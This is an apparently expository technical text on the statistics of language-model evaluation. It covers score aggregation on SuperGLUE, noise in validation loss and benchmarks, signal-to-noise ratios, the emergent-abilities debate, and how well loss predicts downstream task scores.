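The three weak models scored 8.6 to 17.4 points below the baseline in the first experiment, several times any plausible estimate of the noise in a suite average. The scores of Shazeer's versions span about 2 points. A suite can therefore be reliable for separating very different designs but nearly useless for choosing among similar ones. Dehghani and colleagues' analysis includes both cases.

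A similar pattern appears in tests of how often chat models give harmful answers. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under various combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The ranks of the six most stable models had standard deviations of at most 0.78 places, while those of the other seven, which had middling average ranks, had standard deviations between 1.30 and 2.57. Part of this difference arises because a model in first place can only move down. But models in the middle also have the most similar scores, so a small change in score moves a model past several others.

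### Averaging the scores

Even with a fixed set of tasks and no noise, the ranking depends on how the task scores are combined. SuperGLUE uses the arithmetic mean. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) argue that this is wrong for tasks that differ in difficulty and size, and they re-rank the May 2021 leaderboard using the geometric and harmonic means. The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product of the n scores, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Both punish a low score on any task more than the arithmetic mean does. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 62 and a harmonic mean of 54.

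On the official leaderboard, the human baseline ranked third with 89.8, behind DeBERTa (90.3) and T5 + Meena (90.2). In the re-ranking by geometric mean, humans came first, with 88.7 against 87.6 and 87.1. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that no model had yet reached human level on SuperGLUE.

But their re-ranking changed two things at once. The official score covers the eight tasks, while their geometric mean covers ten columns of the leaderboard, including two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out. Calculating both means over both sets of tasks, from the scores they list, shows which change mattered:

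| | Arithmetic, 8 tasks | Geometric, 8 tasks | Arithmetic, 10 tasks | Geometric, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.8 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| DeBERTa | 90.3 | 89.9 | 88.3 | 87.6 |
| T5 + Meena | 90.2 | 89.8 | 87.7 | 87.1 |

Humans are third on the eight tasks with either mean and first on the ten with either mean. The two extra sets moved them up, mainly because humans scored 76.6 on one of them and DeBERTa 66.7. The geometric mean by itself slightly hurts humans on the eight tasks, widening DeBERTa's lead from 0.5 to 0.8 points. This follows from a standard approximation:

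geometric mean ≈ arithmetic mean − variance / (2 × arithmetic mean)

Human scores vary more from task to task, from 66.9 on MultiRC to 100 on COPA and WSC, so they lose more.

The main result in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* is therefore another case of task selection. Leaving out only MultiRC, where humans score 9 points below DeBERTa, has the same effect and puts humans ahead, 93.1 to 92.3.

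Other comparisons confirm that the type of mean usually has little effect on rankings. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long inputs, combines three category scores by harmonic mean. Ranking its 26 models by arithmetic or geometric mean instead gave rank correlations of at least 0.995 with the official ranking, and no model moved more than three places.

Judging each model by its weakest task changes the rankings much more. A position paper, *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026), applied this rule to two leaderboards from HELM, Stanford's collection of language-model tests. On one, with 22 models, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking by mean, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on a set of maths problems. On the other, with 54 models and ten tasks, none of the top five by mean was in the top five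 by weakest task. Someone who needs a model that never fails badly might prefer this rule. On SuperGLUE, only MultiRC would count, because it is the lowest score for humans and for all eight of Shazeer's versions. Humans would rank below all five of the systems that Shavrina and Malykh list beside them.

### Counting places instead of points

Another approach is to rank the models on each task and combine the ranks. The Borda rule gives a model one point for every model it beats on a task and adds up the points over the tasks. This stops CB from dominating just because its scores vary widely, but a lead in score of 0.01 points then counts as much as a lead of 10.

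The Borda rule ranks Bilinear first among Shazeer's versions, with an average place of 3.1, ahead of SwiGLU with 3.8 and GEGLU with 4.0. This changes the winner, since SwiGLU has the highest suite average. The main finding still holds, because all five gated versions rank ahead of the three plain ones.

Published results disagree about how much the Borda rule changes the public SuperGLUE leaderboard. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the mean for 24 systems and reports the same top three and a Kendall correlation of 0.91. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of only 0.24 for 22 systems. The 0.91 is more believable. The 0.24 can't be right, because *Vote'n'Rank* also reports that the two rules agree on which systems are in the top five and which are in the last seven. Even if the rules ordered the systems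 in opposite ways within each of those groups and among the ten in between, the correlation would still be 0.34.

Colombo and colleagues ranked the systems on random subsets of tasks and compared each ranking with the one on all tasks. Rankings by the Borda rule changed less with the choice of tasks than rankings by the mean, though a stable ranking is not necessarily correct.

Other voting rules changed the top of the leaderboard in Rofin and colleagues' experiments, and humans came first on SuperGLUE under three of them. The plurality rule counts the tasks a system wins, the Dowdall rule gives a first place twice the weight of a second, and the Copeland rule compares systems two at a time and subtracts each one's losses from its wins. Among the six entries that Shavrina and Malykh list, humans have the highest score on five of the eight tasks, and a rule that ignores margins does not penalize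 them for how far behind they are on MultiRC.

Under a rank-based rule, adding a model to a leaderboard can reverse the order of two others, which can't happen under an average. The Borda rule, for example, gives a model one point for each model it beats on each task. Suppose model A beats model B on five tasks and loses on three, so A leads by 5 points to 3. A third model, C, then comes last on the five tasks that A wins and lands between B and A on the other three. A now has 10 points and B has 11, so B overtakes A although neither model's scores have changed. Rofin and colleagues built up the SuperGLUE leaderboard one system at a time, in random order, and counted how often a newcomer changed the order of the first two. This happened 5.4 times on average under the Borda rule and never under the mean.

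Comparing models two at a time avoids some of these problems but can fail to produce a ranking. Model A can beat B on most tasks, B can beat C, and C can beat A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) notes that such cycles are the known drawback of majority voting between models. On SuperGLUE with equal task weights, Rofin and colleagues found no system that beat every other system on most tasks.

Of the 22 systems, 10 would each rank first under some set of task weights. T5, for example, would rank first if BoolQ and the exact-match score on MultiRC each counted for half of the total. The other 12, including RoBERTa, would not rank first under any weights.

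## Why validation loss varies less

Fine-tuning, the choice of checkpoint and the small number of questions all add noise to a task score. Validation loss involves no fine-tuning, and checkpoint choice and sample size affect it much less.

### Millions of tokens instead of a hundred questions

Validation loss is an average over N tokens, so its standard error is the standard deviation of one token's surprisal divided by √N. Most tokens are easy to predict and a few are very hard, so suppose that standard deviation is 3 nats. On a million tokens, the standard error is 3/1,000 = 0.003 nats. COPA accuracy is an average over 100 answers and has a standard error of 4.5 points.

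This calculation treats every token as a separate draw, but tokens come in documents. A contract full of unusual names is hard to predict from beginning to end, so a second token from it adds less information than a token from a new document. If each document has m tokens, and the surprisals of two tokens in the same document have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the loss grows by a factor of

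1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 1,000 tokens per document, even a correlation of 0.01 between token losses in the same document multiplies the variance of the mean loss by about 11. The standard error rises by a factor of √11, to 0.0099 nats, so the million tokens give the same precision as about 91,000 independent ones.

Using more text makes validation loss less noisy, and more text is easy to get because nobody has to label it. *Paloma* (2023), a collection of held-out texts for measuring loss in many domains, samples whole documents until most domains have 100,000 tokens. Its measurements show that perplexity varies steadily less between random samples as the samples grow. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) used 100 million validation tokens to reduce this noise, while two earlier studies had used 4 million and 10 million.

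Comparing two models on the same tokens reduces the error further because, as with test questions, the variation they share cancels out of the difference. If r is the correlation between the two models' surprisals on the same token, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − r). Similar models have high surprisal on almost the same tokens, so r can be close to 1. At r = 0.97, pairing makes the error nearly six times smaller. It only halved the error for two models that disagreed on a tenth of the SuperGLUE questions.

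The table continues the example. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the differences between the models are as correlated within documents as the surprisals are.

| Validation tokens | Standard error of one loss, independent tokens (nats) | With correlation within documents | Standard error of the paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0095 | 0.031 | 0.0077 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0099 | 0.0024 |
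| 10,000,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0031 | 0.0008 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |

With a million tokens, the 0.05-nat gap between the best and worst of Shazeer's versions would be about 20 standard errors, but the 0.003-nat gap between GEGLU and SwiGLU would be little more than one standard error. With 100 million tokens, sampling error would hardly matter even for the smaller gap.

### No fine-tuning and little choice of checkpoint

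Researchers compute validation loss directly from the pretrained model, so failed fine-tuning runs like those on RTE can't affect it. Measuring a finished model's loss twice on the same text gives the same number.

The choice of checkpoint also affects validation loss less. When a model trains on each document once, its validation loss normally keeps falling until the end of pretraining, so the last checkpoint is the obvious one to report. Task accuracy moves up and down between checkpoints. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of one run.

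Researchers sometimes select by loss too. Min pretrained models with many passes over the same text, which eventually makes validation loss rise again as the model memorises the text, so Min reported the lowest loss from each run. But the inflation from picking the best result is proportional to the noise. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.005 nats, the best of ten runs would look about 0.008 nats better than average, which is a sixth of the range of Shazeer's losses. On COPA, the same selection adds 4.2 points, nearly half the range of Shazeer's scores.

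### Probabilities instead of right and wrong

Accuracy reduces each of the model's probabilities to a 1 or a 0 and discards the remaining information. Suppose two models answer four two-option questions, and the table lists the probability each model assigns to the right answer.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
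| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Mean surprisal of the right answer (nats) | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Model B is better on every question, but the accuracies are equal because no probability crossed 0.5. The loss on the right answers fell by 41%.

Accuracy can also change when loss barely does. If a model's probability for the right answer to one COPA question rises from 0.499 to 0.501, its accuracy on the 100 questions rises by a full point, while its mean surprisal falls by 0.00004 nats. Changes in probability of this size happen between any two runs, so a question near the threshold is right in some runs and wrong in others without any meaningful difference between the models. If the probability varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the question's score of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5.

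Surprisal has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate a loss measured on a small set. If a model lowers its probability for one right answer from 0.01 to 0.0001, its mean surprisal over 100 questions rises by 0.046 nats, but its accuracy does not change. Over millions of tokens, such mistakes average out.

### The spread between pretraining runs

Two pretraining runs of the same recipe reach different validation losses, and more validation text can't remove that difference. In Shazeer's short runs, with models about the size of T5's baseline, the standard deviation across runs was about 0.005 nats. The difference in loss between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.007 nats, and with ten million validation tokens, nearly all of that comes from variation between runs.

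Larger models may vary less. Min pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separately sampled pools of a billion tokens, under four combinations of training settings and length. The standard deviation of the loss across the pools was between 0.0002 and 0.003 nats. These figures include the effect of the different text in each pool, but three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely.

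### Bits per byte

Validation loss gets its stability partly from measuring something other than the tasks. Researchers who care about the tasks can keep the questions and drop the threshold, by measuring how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(answer | question) / (number of bytes in the answer)

The logarithm to base 2 gives the surprisal in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. An English letter is one byte, so if a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the answer "blue", the surprisal is 2 bits over 4 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte. At a probability of 0.5, the score would be 0.25 bits per byte, which is better because lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes the score comparable between models whose tokenizers split the answer differently.

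This measure removes the threshold and works on the pretrained model without fine-tuning. It still has sampling error, because bits per byte on COPA would be an average over 100 answers.

Validation loss also ignores the wrong answers. Suppose pretraining raises a model's probability for the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20 and its probability for a wrong answer from 0.08 to 0.25. Bits per byte improves, but the model now picks the wrong answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to scoring multiple-choice questions by the perplexity of the right option. It cites an earlier experiment in which the perplexity of right and wrong options fell together for most of pretraining and separated only near the end. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*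 (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) argues that accuracy is harder to forecast than pretraining loss for the same reason, since a forecast of accuracy must also predict how much probability goes to a few specific wrong answers.

### Signal and noise

A low spread is not enough to make a measure useful. A test that gave every model the same score would have no noise and would also be worthless. Heineman and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, therefore measured how far a benchmark spreads different models apart, and divided that by how much the score of one model fluctuates:

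noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last n checkpoints / their mean

signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) / mean score of all models

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

For models of about 1.5 billion parameters, HellaSwag has a signal of 0.180 and a noise of 0.005, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 39.8 (calculated before rounding). BoolQ has a signal of 0.116 and a noise of 0.024, for a ratio of 4.9.

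Fluctuation between checkpoints can substitute for the spread between training runs, and it takes less compute to measure. Heineman and colleagues tested this substitute by pretraining twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with a large spread between those runs also had large fluctuations between checkpoints (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order).

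The full study covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models in 14 sizes, from 60 million to 32 billion parameters, though 120 of the 465 are successive checkpoints of four models. Its main test imitates a common situation in which a team has 25 candidate training corpora and trains a small model on each to predict which would be best for a large model. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 pairs of corpora that the small and large models put in the same order. Guessing gives 50%, and the measure equals (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation.

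Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks.

When scored by accuracy or a similar measure, HellaSwag and the trivia benchmarks TriviaQA and Jeopardy had high ratios, but the ratios depended on model size. HellaSwag's fell from 39.8 at 1.5 billion parameters to 8.2 at 32 billion, where the models' scores were closer together. The ratio for Minerva MATH, a set of maths problems, rose from 2.3 to 10.2 over the same range. BoolQ, the only SuperGLUE task in the study, had a low ratio at every size, between 1.2 and 4.9.

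Heineman and colleagues cite BoolQ as a benchmark with high noise between checkpoints despite low statistical variability. This is probably because every answer is yes or no. If a pretrained model leans slightly further towards "yes" at one checkpoint, its answers to many questions near the threshold change together.

Larger tests were not always more reliable. A random sample of 1,000 questions from ARC Easy, the easier half of the science questions, had a higher decision accuracy than all 14,000 questions of MMLU. A set of more than 30,000 questions written by a language model was the noisiest of the six benchmarks in that comparison.

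### What the changes gained

Heineman and colleagues tried three ways to raise the ratio. One was to keep only the subjects of a benchmark with the highest ratios. For MMLU, using 16 of the 57 subjects gave a higher ratio than the full set and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this is weak evidence.

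Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average by 2.4 points when the scores were in bits per byte. With accuracy and similar scores, it raised decision accuracy from 62% to 77%, presumably because there was more noise to remove. On most individual benchmarks the change was less than a point, and on some it was negative.

Replacing accuracy with bits per byte gave the largest improvement. The table shows results for 1-billion-parameter models. The researchers predicted the ranking of these models from 150-million-parameter models.

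| Benchmark | Ratio, accuracy | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, accuracy (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3 | 85.3 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns, like WSC) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7 | 75.0 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 3.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 | 55.0 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
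| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

Chance alone would put the best and worst of 25 equally good models about 3.9 standard deviations apart, so a ratio below 3.9 is no evidence that a benchmark separates the models. With accuracy or a similar score, the ratio is below 3.9 on 14 of the 30 benchmarks, including every maths test, but with bits per byte it is below 3.9 only on WinoGrande and BBH.

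BoolQ's ratio rose from 1.5 to 64.8, but its decision accuracy reached only 62%, so a high ratio doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. The 25 models differ reliably in how well they predict BoolQ answers, but their order at 150 million parameters is a poor guide to their order at a billion. Averaging checkpoints can't fix that, because the small models' order is stable but differs from the large models' order.

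Decision accuracy also uses the same score for small and large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large models, but not necessarily which large model solves more problems.

Min's study, published in October 2026, found a similar difference on eight multiple-choice benchmarks when it varied the batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each weight update. Validation loss followed a smooth U-shaped curve. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was lowest, at 2.977, with 64 sequences and rose to 3.124 with 512. Accuracy curves were more jagged. Bits per byte followed a U-shaped curve on HellaSwag for all three models, and on the average of the eight benchmarks for the largest and smallest models. In those cases, the batch size with the best bits per byte was close to the one with the lowest validation loss.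 Some of this agreement is expected, since bits per byte is also a loss, measured on different text.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The threshold in accuracy is also central to a dispute about larger differences between models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, described tasks on which small models score no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly do well. They called the ability to do such tasks emergent.

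Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the researcher's choice of score can create such jumps. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law with constants c > 0 and α < 0:

L(N) = (N/c)^α

The probability of getting one token right is then e^−L(N), which also rises smoothly. But an exact-match score for a five-digit sum needs all five digits to be right. If each digit is one token and the errors are independent, the probability is

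e^(−5L(N))

As the probability per digit rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. The model's skill improves in even steps, but its accuracy seems to jump suddenly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, a model that gets 0.2% of answers fully correct would get every answer wrong 78% of the time, and a reader would conclude that it can't add at all.

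Schaeffer and colleagues scored the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. Performance jumped under exact match as the models got larger, but it improved gradually when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. They then kept exact match and added test questions, and found that even the smallest models were above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, two of the 39 scores used there.

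Wei and colleagues had themselves observed that, on some tasks, the loss of small models improved while their accuracy stayed at chance. They still counted those abilities as emergent because they could not straightforwardly predict from the loss when accuracy would rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, gives a simple version of the argument, in which a hidden score grows with the logarithm of model size and the result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses a threshold.

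In reply, Du and colleagues pretrained more than 30 models on the same kind of text and plotted their scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of a set of school maths problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. When the team rescored MMLU and the Chinese exam with two continuous measures, performance still began to improve at the same loss.

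One of those measures was the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. It improved before the turning point, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't show progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 0.25 has a better score of 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth curves of Schaeffer and colleagues show the same effect, and that only the largest model does better than guessing.

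The two sides disagree less than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues write that their argument doesn't rule out emergent abilities, and Du and colleagues describe scores that climb gradually, rather than jumping, once they rise above chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Sun and Wang statistically analyzed more than 5,000 leaderboard results and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks, including MMLU.

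Some abrupt differences between models remain under a continuous score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition from different seeds and fell into two groups, those that could handle longer numbers and those that could not. The two groups were still distinct when each model was scored by its largest loss on any token of the answer. The failed fine-tuning runs on RTE are probably similar. A model that has learned nothing assigns poor probabilities as well as giving wrong answers, so bits per byte would separate those runs from the successful ones, as accuracy does.

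## How well validation loss predicts task scores

Validation loss barely changes from run to run, but that is only useful if it also predicts task scores. Across Shazeer's eight versions, validation loss and the SuperGLUE average had a rank correlation of 0.86, but most of that came from the difference between gated and plain networks. In studies with dozens or hundreds of models, which give a better estimate, loss predicts task scores well when the models' losses are far apart and poorly when they are nearly equal.

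### Fifty-one changes to the Transformer

The main table in Narang and colleagues' paper lists a baseline with 223 million parameters and 51 variants of it. The variants change features such as the activation function, the number of layers, parameter sharing between layers and the attention step. Most have about as many parameters as the baseline or need about as much computation.

Narang and colleagues pretrained every model on about 34 billion tokens of C4 and measured its loss on held-out C4 text. They also ran the first eighth of pretraining five times for each variant. The standard deviation of the loss across those five runs was 0.007 nats for the median variant, but about 0.3 nats for two variants that share one set of parameters across all layers and compress the table of token vectors.

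They then fine-tuned each model on SuperGLUE and two other tasks, XSum and WebQuestions. In XSum, the model writes a short summary of a news article, and its score, ROUGE-2, measures how many word pairs the summary shares with a human-written one. In WebQuestions, the model answers factual questions from memory.

The rank correlation with loss was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for XSum and 0.69 for WebQuestions. Narang and colleagues called the relationship "surprisingly weak", because earlier work had suggested a stronger one. They thought a lower loss might help less on tasks that depend on knowledge than on classification or summarising.

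Sampling noise may be a simpler explanation for the WebQuestions result. Scores rise in steps of about 0.26 points, which implies a validation set of about 378 questions. At an accuracy of 24%, the standard error is 2.2 points, and 41 of the 52 models score within 3 points of one another. Noise of that size would lower the correlation even if knowledge followed loss closely.

### Range restriction

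The 52 losses run from 1.758 to 2.385. A correlation over that whole range mostly reflects large differences, such as the gap between a good design and one that shares all its layers. It is little help in comparing two models 0.01 nats apart. The correlation between two quantities shrinks among cases where one of them varies little, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose the task score falls by b points for each nat of loss, and everything else that affects the score adds scatter with a standard deviation of σ points. If the losses in a group of models have a standard deviation of s, the size of the correlation is

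r = bs / √(b²s² + σ²)

Choosing models with similar losses reduces s without changing σ, so r falls even though the relationship between loss and score stays the same.

The table below gives rank correlations recalculated from the published results, first for all 52 models and then for those close to the baseline's loss of 1.838. A positive correlation means that lower loss goes with a higher score. The last column gives the share of model pairs in which the model with the lower loss also has the higher SuperGLUE average, excluding pairs with equal losses.

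| Models | Number | Standard deviation of loss | SuperGLUE | XSum | WebQuestions | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 0.118 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 84% |
| Within 0.05 nats of the baseline | 29 | 0.024 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 77% |
| Within 0.01 nats of the baseline | 12 | 0.007 | 0.23 | −0.38 | −0.29 | 56% |

Among models within 0.05 nats in loss, loss still predicts SuperGLUE fairly well, but the other two tasks much less well. Among the 12 models within 0.01 nats, there is no detectable relationship. With 12 models, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.59 in either direction, so the negative correlations don't mean that lower loss hurts scores. These models' SuperGLUE averages still range over 4.8 points. The GELU and ReLU models, for example, have the same loss but score 4.1 points apart.

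The formula accounts for most of this. A straight line fitted to the middle group, excluding the outlier transparent attention, gives b = 54 points per nat and σ = 1.4 points, so an improvement of 0.01 nats goes with about half a point on SuperGLUE. With these values, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.25 for the 12 closest models, compared with the observed 0.23. For all 52 models it predicts 0.98, which is too high because the weakest designs scatter much more widely around the line.

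The same line gives an estimate of how often the model with the lower loss has the higher SuperGLUE average. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, this happens 61% of the time when the losses are 0.01 nats apart, 71% at 0.02 and 91% at 0.05.

When the two measures disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. If a SuperGLUE average varied between runs by only 0.42 points, as in T5's repeated training, most of the 1.4-point scatter would be real differences that loss does not predict. But the two rows that appear to describe the same baseline differ by 2.5 points, and noise of that size could explain all of the scatter. A low correlation among similar models is weak evidence against loss as a measure of quality, since noisy task scores would produce it even if loss were a perfect one.

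### Fitting a curve across model sizes

Developers who plan large training runs want to predict task scores from loss, because they can already predict the loss of a large model from small ones. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained them on three corpora of web text (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb) and gave them tasks without fine-tuning. They fitted the average error rate on the tasks as a function of validation loss L:

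Err(L) = ε − k e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ set how much and how fast the error falls as the loss improves. Gadre and colleagues fitted the curve to six models with at most 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The table shows how far off the prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate.

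| Training corpus | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

Validation loss predicts the average score across tasks very well, but it is a poor predictor of scores on single tasks such as LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and OpenBookQA (answering science questions). If a prediction is off by 80% of the true value, a true error rate of 25% would be predicted as 45% or 5%. Single tasks deviate from the curve in different directions, and many of these deviations cancel in the average.

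The 0.05% error is partly luck, since leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the error on the same average to 10.64%. Gadre and colleagues also selected the 17 tasks from 46, keeping those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by 10 points or more. The 17 include BoolQ and COPA. They report that adding tasks near chance, such as MMLU, did not invalidate the result.

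Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) make a stronger claim for loss as a predictor of task scores in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They studied how to train language models when text is scarcer than computing power. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples of one corpus, Dolma-3. Some models were trained on each text once, some on each text many times, and some also on paraphrases written by another language model. The three methods give different losses for the same amount of original text, so they could also have given different task scores for the same loss.

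Qin and colleagues plotted task performance against validation loss and found that models of all the sizes and training methods they tested fall on a single curve. This holds for mean accuracy on five tasks (LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, RACE and SQuAD). It also holds for bits per byte on harder benchmarks, such as maths and programming problems, where these small models do little better than guessing. The researchers concluded that validation loss predicts task performance whatever the training method.

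The evidence that validation loss predicts task scores is good for large differences in loss. Qin and colleagues' fitted formula gives a loss of about 3.8 for the smallest model and 2.5 for the largest after training on 30 billion tokens. That gap of 1.3 nats is twice the full range of loss among Narang and colleagues' variants. On a plot that wide, two recipes 0.02 nats apart almost overlap, so a reader could not see whether the one with the lower loss scores higher.

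### Small gaps in recent studies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared models with differences of the size that most teams face. They trained a 150-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens, which makes it memorise the text. To slow memorisation, they replaced some tokens with random ones, reversed some passages, or had the model predict a token further ahead than the next one. They then tested eight models without fine-tuning on HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), ARC Challenge, WinoGrande and COPA. The last column below is recalculated from their scores.

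| Change to the text | Validation loss | Mean accuracy, 5 tasks (%) | Mean without COPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.792 | 42.9 | 39.1 |
| Reversal and distant targets | 3.824 | 42.1 | 38.9 |
| Random tokens | 3.826 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
| Distant targets | 3.870 | 43.3 | 39.2 |
| Random tokens and reversal | 3.884 | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Random tokens and distant targets | 3.909 | 41.2 | 38.4 |
| Reversal | 3.910 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
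| None | 4.000 | 41.0 | 38.7 |

All seven altered models have lower loss and higher mean accuracy than the unaltered one, so lower loss helped on average. But the seven rank differently by loss than by accuracy. The most accurate model is only fourth by loss, and the rank correlation across all eight models is about 0.6, below the 0.74 at which a correlation would be unlikely to arise by chance.

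The accuracies are a weak test, though. Guessing would average 40% on these five tasks, and the best model reaches 43.3%. That model ranks first only because of COPA, where it answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and the unaltered model answered 50. Without COPA, the model trained with random tokens comes first, and one altered model falls behind the unaltered one. Chen and colleagues had already dropped five other tasks that didn't distinguish the models at all. They ranked their methods by loss and used accuracy only as supporting evidence, which seems right for models this small.

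*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports a similar case. It compares two training algorithms, Muon and AdamW, on a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, a design that does not use attention. The final losses differed by 0.017 nats. Muon scored higher on four of the seven tasks and AdamW on three, with mean accuracies of 41.7% for Muon and 42.0% for AdamW. The paper concludes that loss and accuracy "decouple" at this size. But Chen and colleagues estimate that a 0.05-nat difference in loss corresponds to one or two points of mean accuracy in their models. At that rate, 0.017 nats would correspond to 0.3 to 0.7 points, too little to detect by comparing two models on seven tasks.

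In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) attribute mismatches between perplexity and task scores to perplexity itself. They compared ordinary pretraining with five methods that save memory by restricting the updates or the weights to simpler matrices. With each method, they trained models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters on C4. Scores rose with model size on all 11 tasks, which include COPA and ReCoRD. But at some sizes, the methods ranked differently by perplexity than by task score.

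Shivagunde and colleagues predicted the scores better when they added measurements of the trained network, such as how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. This suggests that loss misses something about the model that matters for tasks. The evidence is limited because their 90 checkpoints come from only 18 combinations of method and size, and five checkpoints from one run are not independent.

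### Why two analyses of the same models disagree

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, separately examined each of the 46 tasks in the results published by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

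The two papers cover the same models but mostly address different questions. Gadre and colleagues asked whether loss predicts an average over tasks that small models can already do to some extent. Lourie, Hu and Cho asked whether it predicts each task, including those on which small models are guessing. Gadre and colleagues reported the large errors on single tasks in their own table and left single-task prediction to future work. Loss can be relied on to predict whether a larger model will be better in general, but not to predict a particular BoolQ score.

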